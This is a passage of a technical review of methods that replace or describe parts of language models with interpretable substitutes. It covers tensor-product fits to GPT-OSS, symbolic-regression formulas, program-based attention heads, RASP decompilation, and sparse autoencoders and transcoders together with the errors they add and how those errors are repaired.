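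This explanation is reasonable, but the 96% measures how well the decoder reads an ideal encoding, which can contain more than the period's vector does. The equation is built from the sentence itself, with every word correctly labelled by position, so it can clearly represent a word that the language model stored only faintly in that vector. The departures may also be noise only for reconstructing the sentence, and the language model might use them to predict what comes next.

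A more basic limitation is that a newly trained decoder read the equation's vectors in these experiments. The language models never had to use those vectors, so the results don't show that they read their own periods in this way. McCoy and colleagues give this as one reason for the larger experiment on GPT-OSS.

The period vectors also encoded more about word order than about grammar. Roles taken from a sentence's parse tree fitted them worse than bidirectional roles did, even when the decoder had to produce a parse instead of the sentence. Other tokens may store more syntax, and some in GPT-OSS apparently do.

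### Replacing the input vectors of GPT-OSS

The main experiment used six tasks from arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar. Each prompt had a fixed part, containing instructions or worked examples, followed by a new problem. The researchers left the vectors for the fixed part unchanged. For each token of the problem and the formatting markers after it, they replaced the vector in each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers (counting the initial embedding) with the output of an equation fitted to that layer. The model then generated its answer using its own weights, while its attention read from the substituted vectors.

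In the most successful role scheme, each token's vector contains that token and every earlier token in the problem. Each token's role combines its own place with the place of the token whose vector contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" is a sum of three token-role pairs: "the" as the determiner of the subject, "spy" as the subject noun, and "helped" as the verb. Each role also records that the vector belongs to the verb.

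With this scheme, average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's original accuracy, with the largest gap on arithmetic. The original accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passive sentences and above 96% on the other tasks.

As with the compressed models that Dutta and colleagues studied, individual answers could change even if the score stays stable, especially on syllogisms, where GPT-OSS gets about a quarter wrong.

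Some role schemes might also fit better just because they have more roles, and so more parameters to train. The table gives the number of roles in the best scheme and in its closest general-purpose alternative, which also lets each token hold all earlier tokens but uses only word order.

| Task | What GPT-OSS has to do | Word-order roles | Task-specific roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Evaluate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3 | 94 | 185 |
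| Syllogisms | Pick the first valid conclusion from four | 1,956 | 1,772 |
| Code execution | Give the result of a short Python call | 1,329 | 3,771 |
| Passivization | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | 993 | 1,130 |
| Tense reinflection | Put a past-tense sentence in the present | 993 | 1,130 |
| Question formation | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | 1,038 | 1,283 |

The task-specific scheme was more accurate than the word-order scheme on all six tasks. It also had more roles on five of them, but the number of roles can't explain all of these results. On syllogisms, the task-specific scheme was more accurate with fewer roles. In code execution, a simpler task-specific scheme with 99 roles slightly outperformed the word-order scheme, which had 1,329. In the earlier experiments on letter networks, a scheme that identified each letter by its neighbours had 729 roles and did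 worse than the bidirectional scheme, which had 21. The difference in role counts could matter on the three grammar tasks, where the word-order scheme was nearly as accurate.

The equation has a term for each input token but none for intermediate results, such as the −12 needed to compute −2 + 3 × −4. GPT-OSS presumably has to do much of the calculation after the substitution, in the layers that process the answer. If it normally starts calculating while processing the problem, the substitution would discard some of that work, which might be why performance fell most on arithmetic.

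### Editing one word or one position

Because the equation is a sum, a researcher can remove one term and add another. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues introduced this in 2020 under the name constituent surgery. To turn the list QMZ into QMU, one takes the network's own vector and computes

h(QMZ) − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third)

If the network uses the structure in the equation, it should now behave as if its input had been QMU. The edit usually changes every entry of the vector by a small, specific amount, so Z doesn't need its own neuron.

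Edits of this kind worked almost perfectly on the letter networks. They take more work in GPT-OSS because, under the best role scheme, every later token also holds a copy of the word. Changing "spy" to "astronaut" requires editing the vectors for "spy" and all the tokens after it, in every layer. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, 100 times each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

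In arithmetic, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits like this worked 97.8% of the time. In the programming task, changing which function the code called worked 95% of the time. Other edits kept the words and changed only their roles. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject, so that "the economists stopped the polite tourists" becomes "the polite economists stopped the tourists", worked 98% of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time. Most of the edit types McCoy and colleagues describe score above the overall average, so some other types must score well below it.

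When the researchers edited only the word's own vectors and left its copies in later tokens unchanged, changing a word worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less well. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in the word's own vectors, and its role across many tokens. A retrofit that rewrites one token's hidden state could therefore swap a word fairly easily but would have more trouble rearranging a sentence.

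McCoy and colleagues tested whether edits to roles work only by changing a word's position in the sentence. They found pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two positions, for example from fifth word to eighth, but between different grammatical roles. They then applied each edit to the sentence meant for the other. If only position mattered, the swapped edits would have worked too.

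The edits worked in 94–100% of cases on the right sentence. On the wrong sentence, they worked at most 7% of the time with prepositional phrases, but up to 61% of the time with relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops". Grammatical structure clearly matters, but in sentences with relative clauses GPT-OSS may also be using something closer to plain word order. The test is also the researchers' best response to the two role schemes' close results on grammar, although they ran it on only two of the three grammar tasks.

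### Pairs left out of the fit

A good fit doesn't prove that a network combines fillers and roles systematically. If every filler and every role has its own dimension, the tensor product for each pair has a single nonzero entry, and W can map that pair to any vector. The equation then becomes a lookup table, which tensor products are meant to avoid.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network that gave every letter-and-position pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted this network well but failed completely on pairs missing from its training data. On a network built from real tensor products, it succeeded on missing pairs too. The test of systematic binding is therefore to leave some pairs out when fitting the equation. For example, if the fitting data never includes C in third place, the equation has to predict that vector from C in other positions and other letters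 in third place.

The researchers compared DISCOVER with a strategy that gets all the familiar pairs right and places the leftover letters at random. With n unfamiliar pairs, this strategy has a 1 in n! chance of success, or 1 in 6 for three pairs. DISCOVER did much better on nearly all the letter networks when several pairs were unfamiliar. It also did better on the period vectors of all seven language models, apart from some results in the first layer.

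To achieve this, the researchers had to add a penalty for using more dimensions than the equation needs, which makes the equation less likely to become a lookup table. They set the penalty's strength using one group of withheld pairs and tested on another. In the three language models they used to tune it, the penalty raised accuracy on unfamiliar pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%.

On GPT-OSS, the method passed on every task except arithmetic. In the tuning data, where each problem had two unfamiliar pairs, accuracy was at least 94% on the other five tasks and 43% on arithmetic. Random placement would give 50%. Each of the three number slots was missing three of the ten digits, so there may have been too little left to learn from, or GPT-OSS may not combine digits and slots systematically. Either way, the substitution and the edits in arithmetic could have succeeded with an equation that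 had learned each pair separately, so they are weaker evidence for symbolic structure than the same results on the other tasks.

The networks had already seen the withheld pairs, which were new only to the equation. The test therefore doesn't show that a network can handle a combination it hasn't seen, and earlier research suggests that networks are often bad at this. For example, Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic vectors only for combinations that appear in their training data.

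### How far the result reaches

For each task, McCoy and colleagues wrote a procedure that assigned roles to the tokens. In arithmetic, a number's role records its slot, whether it is negative and which operators came before it, so the labels already contain some of the analysis of the problem. They say they supplied the roles deliberately, to study how a network represents structure without also having to work out which features it represents. They also point out that Soulos and colleagues fitted a version in 2020 that learned its own roles, though for much smaller networks.

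That is a fair answer to the scientific question but less helpful for retrofitting. All the inputs came from templates or small grammars, and the researchers say a simple symbolic program could do all of these tasks perfectly. Ordinary text has no agreed list of roles, so nobody can yet run the equation over a web page and report the rise in loss. The 2.36 points therefore can't be compared with the rise in loss from splicing sparse autoencoders into a model.

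A successful role scheme may also contain more information than the network does. If a network counts letters only from the left, a scheme that counts from both ends will still fit it, because the fit can ignore the extra information. McCoy and colleagues did not reduce their schemes to the minimum, and they claim only that some tensor product representation fits. They note that most other well-known ways of encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of their equation, and DISCOVER can't distinguish between these encodings.

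The equation also doesn't explain how the network arrives at its vectors. Transformers generally have no component that computes a tensor product of fillers and roles. The researchers compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. For the same reason, the equation can't replace the model to save compute. GPT-OSS's original weights still have to produce the answer, and the equation adds its own. With filler vectors of 100 entries, role vectors of 50 and a hidden state of 2,880, W alone has 14.4 million weights in each layer, or 360 million over 25 layers, and each task needs its own set.

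The full substitution has also been tried on only one model. It took just over 3,000 GPU hours, and the paper came out with only part of its code, so independent checks may take a while.

### Symbols, or something close to them

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a neural network could account for higher thought only by implementing a symbol system. Many of their opponents held that symbols were at best a rough summary of what networks do. McCoy and colleagues take a position between the two, which Smolensky named limitivism, that networks come close to being symbol systems but don't quite become them. As evidence, they cite the edits, which usually worked but failed about one time in ten, and the period vectors, which decoded better after the equation had cleaned them up.

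A connectionist could accept most of this evidence, because even a rough summary can work nine times out of ten on regular sentences. The disagreement is about whether what the equation leaves out is mostly noise, in which case the symbols explain the model's behaviour, or affects that behaviour, in which case they are only part of the explanation. McCoy and colleagues leave this open, but see good reasons to expect that the remainder helps networks combine rules with looser statistical knowledge.

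Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that neural networks now show abilities that have been some of the best evidence for symbols in the human mind, such as combining ideas, producing novelty and learning quickly. McCoy and his colleagues cite that paper, which he also worked on, for the possibility that networks develop symbolic structure because symbol users produced their training data.

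The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, which was online shortly before McCoy and colleagues posted their paper and doesn't discuss it, argues for the connectionist view. It attributes the success of neural networks to their flexibility, which lets them learn both regular and irregular structure. A standard example is the English past tense, which has a regular "-ed" ending and partly patterned exceptions such as "sang" and "rang". On this view, symbol systems are tools that people and networks use, as mathematicians use written equations, and networks can learn to imitate these systems imperfectly.

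The essay's main example comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, a DeepMind system that reasoned in the formal language Lean reached the silver-medal standard, after people translated the problems into Lean. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. This suggests that removing the formal language helped, but it can't explain all of the improvement, because the second system also benefited from a year of general progress.

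All six tasks in the GPT-OSS experiment are regular, so an equation that keeps only fillers and roles should lose the least on them. The past tense or an ordinary paragraph would be a harder test.

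## Formulas and programs in place of whole layers

The equation that McCoy and colleagues fitted to GPT-OSS describes the model's hidden states, but the model's weights still compute the answer. A more drastic approach replaces some of those weights with a formula or a short program. The result should need less compute to run, and perhaps be easier to understand. Researchers have tried this on a few layers and attention heads of small language models, and on complete networks trained for a single simple task.

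### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression fixes the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and fits its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. It combines operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, looking for a formula that fits the data well without being too long. Length is usually the number of nodes when the formula is drawn as a tree, so x₀ + x₁ has a length of three (two variables and a plus sign).

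PySR, an open-source program for symbolic regression, imitates evolution. It keeps several populations of formulas, picks a few at random and usually copies the fittest, judged by both accuracy and length. It then changes, adds or removes a node in the copy, or swaps a branch with another good formula. Now and then it simplifies formulas, tunes their constants and moves some of them between populations. The output is a list of the most accurate formulas found at each length. PySR scores each one by how much it reduces the error per extra node, compared with the next shorter formula on the list:

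score = −log(error / previous error) / (length − previous length)

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a library that applies PySR to neural networks or parts of them. An example in the library's documentation, *LLM Learned Operations*, treats all of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as one function. The model added 50 random pairs of numbers below 1,000, and PySR looked for a formula that predicts its answers, including the wrong ones.

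| Nodes | Formula for the model's answer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,002.9 | 152,241 |
| 3 | x₀ + x₁ | 8,858 |
| 10 | x₀ + x₁ + 1/(0.854 − 0.0124x₀) | 1,657 |
| 22 | x₀ + x₁(0.982 − 0.00000828x₀/sin x₀) + 1/(0.490 − 0.00713x₀) | 916 |

In the 10-node formula, PySR seems to have used seven nodes to match a single answer that was 600 too low, so the formula probably doesn't show how Llama adds. The extra term is tiny for most values of x₀ but drops to about −600 at x₀ = 69. Over the 50 pairs, it lowers the total squared error by about 360,000, which is 600 squared. The 22-node formula contains the same drop. PySR marked that formula as best, although it scored only 0.09, compared with 1.57 for the 10-node formula.

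### Replacing Qwen's feed-forward layers

To replace part of a network, SymTorch records the part's inputs and outputs on sample data, fits a separate formula to each output and runs the formulas instead. Tan and colleagues tried this on the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each of the 28 feed-forward layers takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. PySR, which searches for the formulas, can't handle that many variables because the number of possible formulas grows very quickly as inputs are added.

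The researchers therefore compressed the vectors first, using principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the directions along which vectors vary most and describes each vector by its position along the top few. They kept 32 directions for a layer's input and 8 for its output, so eight formulas in 32 variables replaced the layer. A final projection expanded the eight results back to 1,536 numbers. The two projections need about 61,000 weights, compared with 41 million in the original layer.

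Tan and colleagues fitted the compression on 178,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and the formulas on 6,000 samples. They replaced each layer on its own, ranked the layers by how much this worsened perplexity, and then replaced them cumulatively, starting with the layer whose replacement did the least harm. The first seven were all in the middle of the network, between layers 10 and 17.

They also ran two baselines. One compressed the inputs and outputs in the same way but kept the original layer in between. The other skipped the layer. The table shows the rise in perplexity on held-out text, from the original 10.79, and the savings from using formulas.

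| Layers replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Layers skipped | Throughput gain | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.44 | +0.45 | +0.57 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 3 | +1.65 | +1.65 | +2.25 | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| 5 | +3.42 | +4.27 | +4.56 | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| 7 | +6.38 | +10.06 | +9.26 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 10 | +19.72 | +58.73 | +40.82 | 28.8% | 26.8% |

Replacing one layer with a formula raises the loss by 0.04 nats, and replacing seven raises it by 0.46. Skipping the layers instead saves the same memory and slightly more time, so the reason to use formulas is their lower perplexity. The formulas recover only 21–34% of the loss added by skipping, depending on the number of layers.

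Tan and colleagues report that the versions with one to seven replaced layers are on the Pareto frontier of small open models, meaning that no rival is at least as good on both speed and perplexity and better on one. Their figures contradict this for the versions with five to seven replaced layers. Llama-3.2-1B has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 6,048 tokens per second. Qwen with five replaced layers has the same perplexity but processes 5,302 tokens per second, and the versions with six and seven are both slower than Llama and worse on perplexity. The comparison is rough because the two model families divide text into tokens differently.

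### The cost of compression

The formulas added almost nothing to the damage from compression. In an earlier version of the experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced three evenly spaced layers with formulas, which raised perplexity by 3.14, while compression alone raised it by 3.11. When they later tested all 28 layers one at a time, the two increases were within 0.07 of each other in 24 of them.

The one exception was the network's second layer, where compression raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raised it by 1,982. A formula that contains division or an exponential can produce enormous values on inputs unlike its training sample, which may explain the larger increase.

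When more than three layers are replaced, the formulas perform better than compression alone, so the performance loss no longer divides neatly into a part from compression and a part from the formulas. This may be because the original layers were not trained on compressed vectors, so they handle them badly and their errors build up from layer to layer. PySR, by contrast, fitted the formulas to compressed inputs.

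The eight short formulas reproduce only 8 of the feed-forward layer's 1,536 output directions, so they don't describe the whole layer. The compression discards the other 1,528 before the formulas are applied. A constant output or a linear map from the 32 inputs to the 8 outputs might have done about as well, but neither was among the baselines.

PCA also keeps the directions with the most variance, which aren't always the ones that matter most, as Gurnee and colleagues found with Claude's workspace directions. If PCA removed similar directions from Qwen, perplexity on Wikipedia text could easily fail to reveal the loss.

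Nobody yet knows how much of the damage further training would repair. Tan and colleagues suggest training LoRA adapters after the replacement, but they did not try this on Qwen. In one of their physics examples, a small model of the Lorenz system (a standard example of chaotic motion), they did fine-tune the network with its formulas in place. That network had far fewer dimensions to compress, so its results are weak evidence about language models.

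### Programs in place of attention patterns

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced attention patterns with Python programs. A head's attention pattern is the full table of its attention weights for a text. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of a head's patterns on children's stories and asked it for a function that would produce the pattern from the text alone. They then showed Claude where the function had done best and worst, and Claude revised it.

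To compare a real pattern A with a predicted pattern B, they divided the overlap by the combined total:

IoU = Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B)

If a token's actual weights on two other tokens are 0.8 and 0.2, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%.

The final library had 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150 to produce. The program that best fitted a head was often one written for a different head, so Hayes and colleagues gave each head the best match in the library. They then replaced heads in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B, starting with the closest matches. The programs set only which tokens each head attended to, and the head's original weights still determined what it copied from them.

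Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity on the children's stories by as little as 16% on average. Accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks held up until 30–40% of the heads were replaced. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that their programs capture almost everything those heads do.

That claim is too strong, because a large share of the well-matched heads look mainly at the first token of the text, whatever it is, and contribute little to the model's performance. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads harmed perplexity no more than replacing them did. On the benchmarks, deletion did as well as replacement for up to about a third of TinyLlama's heads and half of GPT-2's. Each benchmark also had only 200 questions, too few to detect a drop of two or three points.

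Replacing heads with programs kept perplexity lower than deleting them in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B at every level tested, so the programs capture some useful behaviour. The kind of program also matters. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose more than tenfold within the first 5–10% of heads replaced.

### Whole programs from small networks

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to turn entire small recurrent networks into code. For each task, they looked for the smallest network that solved it perfectly, with a hidden state of 1 to 128 entries. They then grouped its hidden states into clusters. In a network that added binary numbers, the states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit.

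Labelling the clusters turns the network into a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table of rules for moving between them. Symbolic regression then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table, and the formula goes into a Python program. This worked on 32 of 62 tasks involving lists of bits or integers.

The method doesn't scale well. Michaud and colleagues labeled the clusters with bits by trying every possible assignment. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and more than 20 trillion for four.

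Transformers are harder because they don't pass along a single state, and because superposition mixes many features in the same vector. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoided the second problem by designing a new architecture, the Discrete Transformer. It keeps every variable in its own slot, and training pushes each attention head towards copying a single value from one position. Each small feed-forward unit normally reads only two variables, which makes it an easy target for PySR. From a network that had learned whether two bits differ, they recovered

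y = a + b − 2ab

which is 1 when exactly one of the bits a and b is 1. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 integer tasks. The failures ranged from 99% accuracy on binary addition to 2% on a physics task called "magnetic". Zhang and colleagues also extracted accurate formulas for five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. But they had to train each network from scratch in the new architecture, so this is an alternative to retrofitting.

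In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with ordinary but very small GPT-2-style transformers, with one to four layers and hidden states of 16 to 256 entries. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The researchers first replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation, as Baroni and colleagues had shown to be possible in GPT-2. They could then rewrite the network exactly as a program, with a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers.

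The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the exact program would have 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues pruned it to three lines, checking that the predictions stayed the same. The short program calculates each character's share of those seen so far and picks the character with the largest share. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task started at 56 lines and ended up equivalent to the three-line one.

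An extraction counted as successful if the program matched the model at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. Extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying, where the model still worked on inputs longer than those in its training. It also succeeded on 9 of the 14 formal languages where the model could handle longer inputs, including strings of correctly nested brackets. It failed on all six tasks where the model couldn't.

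Huang and colleagues suspect that these models rely on heuristics that no short program can express. If they are right, arithmetic may be hard to extract from Llama, whose neurons seem to rely on such heuristics. The researchers haven't applied their method to a large language model. They doubt that a whole model could be expressed as a simple program, but think it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

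### Readable formulas with unreadable variables

Even a perfect extraction may explain little. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier translations of transformers into logic usually give one formula for each entry of the hidden state, so a model with 256 entries needs 256 formulas at each layer. Since features are spread across many entries, no single formula describes anything recognisable. Their own programs don't get longer as the hidden state gets wider, and they use variables indexed by characters or positions, so an entry in one of these variables might be the share of opening brackets so far.

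The formulas for Qwen are less readable than their length suggests. Suppose one of them were

y₃ = 0.8x₅ + sin(x₁₁)

y₃ is easy to calculate, but x₅ and x₁₁ are each weighted sums of 1,536 numbers, and nobody knows what they measure. Nobody knows how y₃ affects the later layers either. By comparison, a + b − 2ab is easy to understand because a and b are bits.

Tan and colleagues had more success with physics for a similar reason. In one of their networks, the variables are properties of particles, such as their positions, and the architecture makes one component compute the force between two particles, so a formula for that component can be a law of physics. A feed-forward layer in a language model isn't limited to one such computation, and PCA selects its variables by variance, whether or not they correspond to any concept.

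## Sparse features in place of dense activations

Researchers studying sparse features start with readable variables instead of short formulas. They look for directions that match something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a part of speech, and accept that the substitute is often much larger than the original layer.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden state x into a list of feature activations z, and then turns z back into an approximation of x:

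z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line gives every feature a score, keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line adds up the vectors of the K features kept, each weighted by its score. Training adjusts the matrices W and the bias vectors b to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder of this kind for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The autoencoder had 18,432 features, with 64 active for each token.

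Older autoencoders set only negative scores to zero and added a penalty on the sum of the activations. Smaller activations reduce the penalty, so training tends to make all of them too small, an effect called shrinkage. TopK doesn't need this penalty. JumpReLU, another common choice, sets every score below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

An autoencoder reconstructs a vector that the model has already computed, so it can't replace a layer. It also doesn't explain well how the layer computes its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, who explored transcoders for this purpose in 2024, point out that a feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing a feature back through a feed-forward layer can therefore produce an unmanageably large circuit.

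A transcoder avoids this by predicting the layer's output y from its input x. Leaving out the biases and writing S for the function that keeps only a few activations, the two designs are

autoencoder: y ≈ D · S(E y)

transcoder: y ≈ D · S(E x)

The encoder E scores the features, and the decoder D holds their output vectors. The transcoder uses the true y only during training, so the original layer can be removed afterward.

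### One token through a spliced model

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries and is (2, 1) when the token "Paris" reaches a feed-forward layer. A transcoder with four features replaces the layer and keeps the top two scores. This example ignores normalisation to keep the arithmetic short.

| Feature | Encoder vector | Score | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (0.5, −1) |
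| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, 2) |

Features 1 and 2 stay active, and the transcoder outputs 2 · (0.5, −1) + 1 · (1, 1) = (2, −1). The model adds this to the hidden state, which becomes (4, 0). If the original layer would have output (2.2, −0.9), the correct hidden state is (4.2, 0.1). The next attention layer computes the key and value for "Paris" from the slightly wrong vector, so the error also affects later tokens that attend to "Paris".

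In return, a researcher can describe what the layer does to this token with two features instead of thousands of neurons. If feature 1 responds to capital cities and feature 2 to French place names, the description may be understandable. The researcher can also easily see how these features affect later ones. A feature in the next layer with the encoder vector (1, 0) would get a score of 4, of which 2 comes from the earlier hidden state, 1 from feature 1 and 1 from feature 2.

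### How errors build up

Splicing a substitute into just one layer can noticeably worsen a model's performance. With OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder spliced in, GPT-4 had the language modeling loss of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Replacing several layers is worse, because each substitute receives the errors of the earlier ones.

Let x be the hidden state in the original model and x′ the hidden state in the spliced model. If F is the original feed-forward layer and T its transcoder, the difference between the two models after the layer is

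(x′ + T(x′)) − (x + F(x)) = (x′ − x) + (F(x′) − F(x)) + (T(x′) − F(x′))

The terms on the right are the existing error, the change it causes in the original layer's output, and the error the transcoder adds. The last term can also grow with depth, because the transcoder was trained on the original model's hidden states and now receives different ones. If every layer increased the existing error by 20% and added another 0.1, the total would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 2.6 after ten.

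Chen and colleagues measured the loss of Llama-3.1-8B after splicing in existing autoencoders with 50 active features per token. The loss was 3.55 nats with three autoencoders and 7.83 with seven, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,500. Five autoencoders at a different set of layers gave a loss of almost 10 nats, which is worse than that of a model that predicts tokens only from how common they are.

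Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer Anthropic model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{ℓ′→ℓ} a_{ℓ′}, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

where a_{ℓ′} holds the activations of the features at layer ℓ′. A single feature can then do what would otherwise take a chain of similar features in successive layers, which makes the circuits simpler.

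The resulting replacement model uses transcoder features in place of the feed-forward layers and keeps the original attention weights. Its most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts when the transcoder had 10 million features, the largest size trained for this model. Separate transcoders for each layer did worse.

The test included only prompts on which the original model predicted the correct token, but with a probability below 80%. The match may well be higher on ordinary text, which also includes easier predictions. Even so, a model that changes half of these answers is a poor substitute for the original.

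### Adding the error back

Since Ameisen and colleagues wanted to explain the original model, they corrected the replacement model separately for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes the full replacement model, which runs on the transcoder's reconstructions alone, from this local replacement model, which adds the reconstruction error back:

e = y − ŷ, so ŷ + e = y

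In the "Paris" example, e is (0.2, 0.1), and adding it restores the correct hidden state, (4.2, 0.1). The researcher records the error at every layer and token and treats it as a constant. Ameisen and colleagues also fixed the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt. Features then affect one another through simple sums, as in the example, and the final output exactly matches the original model's.

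That match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder that produced only zeros would also match once the errors were added back. Its error term would contain the layer's entire output. In practice the error term contains whatever the features missed, and the description does not explain where that came from. Adam Karvonen notes in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that the error term is often among the largest contributors to the result a researcher is trying to explain.

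Ameisen and colleagues used local replacement models to draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to the answer. "National" has little effect in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly influences where the model attends, which the graph doesn't explain because the method holds attention weights fixed.

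The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. The researchers' standard pruning cuts the number of nodes, including features, by a factor of ten and lowers the share of explained behaviour by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

To test a graph, the researchers changed a feature in the original model and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. This test is important for cross-layer transcoders because they can skip steps that the original model takes. If the original model computes a country in layer 3 and its capital in layer 9, a transcoder feature in layer 3 could write the capital directly into layer 9. The output would still be correct, but the graph would show one step instead of two.

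### Repairing a spliced model

The error term doesn't help someone who wants to run the spliced model alone, because computing it requires the original layers. The alternative is to reduce the error through further training.

Chen and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed and trained LoRA adapters in the model around it. An adapter changes a layer's calculation from Wx to Wx + ABx, where A and B are thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, which has a million entries, a rank-16 adapter has 32,000 weights. They trained the adapters to minimise the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the autoencoder.

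On three sizes of Gemma 2, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, 15 million tokens of training closed 30–55% of the gap in loss. The adapters were still improving, so longer training would probably have closed more of the gap. Adapting only the layer after the autoencoder gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers. The loss improved on average but got worse on 37% of tokens.

Accuracy on MMLU recovered less than the best of the loss results would suggest:

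| Model | Original | With autoencoder | With autoencoder and adapters | With adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The adapters recovered between a quarter and a third of the lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the adapters don't harm general capability when the autoencoder is removed. The results for the smallest and largest models fit this conclusion, but the 9-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points.

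In Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats with seven autoencoders, and from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three. The improvements were much larger than with a single autoencoder, which suggests that a good part of the accumulated error is easy to correct.

Karvonen instead trained the autoencoder and left the model unchanged. For the last 25 million tokens of the autoencoder's training, he added the KL divergence to the usual squared error:

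L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

He reset α for every batch so that the two terms had equal weight. On Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, this closed 20–50% of the gap. It generally did at least as well as using the combined objective throughout, in about half the time, when 40 or more features were active per token, but it did worse with only 20.

Once Karvonen had fine-tuned the autoencoder, adding adapters brought almost no further improvement. Even a rank 2 adapter on the autoencoder's own weights gave more than half the benefit of fine-tuning all of them. Karvonen infers that ordinary training leaves a simple error that several methods can correct. If so, the rest of the gap has another cause, and more repairs of the same kind are unlikely to close it.

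### Mixture of Decoders

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the transcoder's error to its form. With K active features, the transcoder's output is a weighted sum of K vectors, so it can vary in at most K directions until a different set of features becomes active. The original layer does not have this restriction.

Their substitute, the Mixture of Decoders, keeps a dense set of neurons z, as many as in the original layer. The sparse choice is between tens of thousands of experts, each with its own output matrix Wₙ:

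y ≈ Σ aₙ Wₙᵀ z

The coefficient aₙ is zero for all but K experts. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, 21,490 separate matrices would need about 51 billion weights. Oldfield and colleagues therefore give all the experts one shared matrix D, and each expert has only a vector cₙ that rescales the entries of D's output. The sum becomes

y ≈ (Σ aₙ cₙ) ∗ (Dᵀ z)

where ∗ multiplies entry by entry. If the shared part produces (2, −1) and the active experts' weighted vectors add up to (1.5, 0.5), the output is (3, −0.5). Each expert's matrix has the same rank as D as long as cₙ contains no zeros, so even one active expert can produce outputs in as many directions as the original layer. The substitute has 37.7 million weights, about eight times as many as the layer it replaces.

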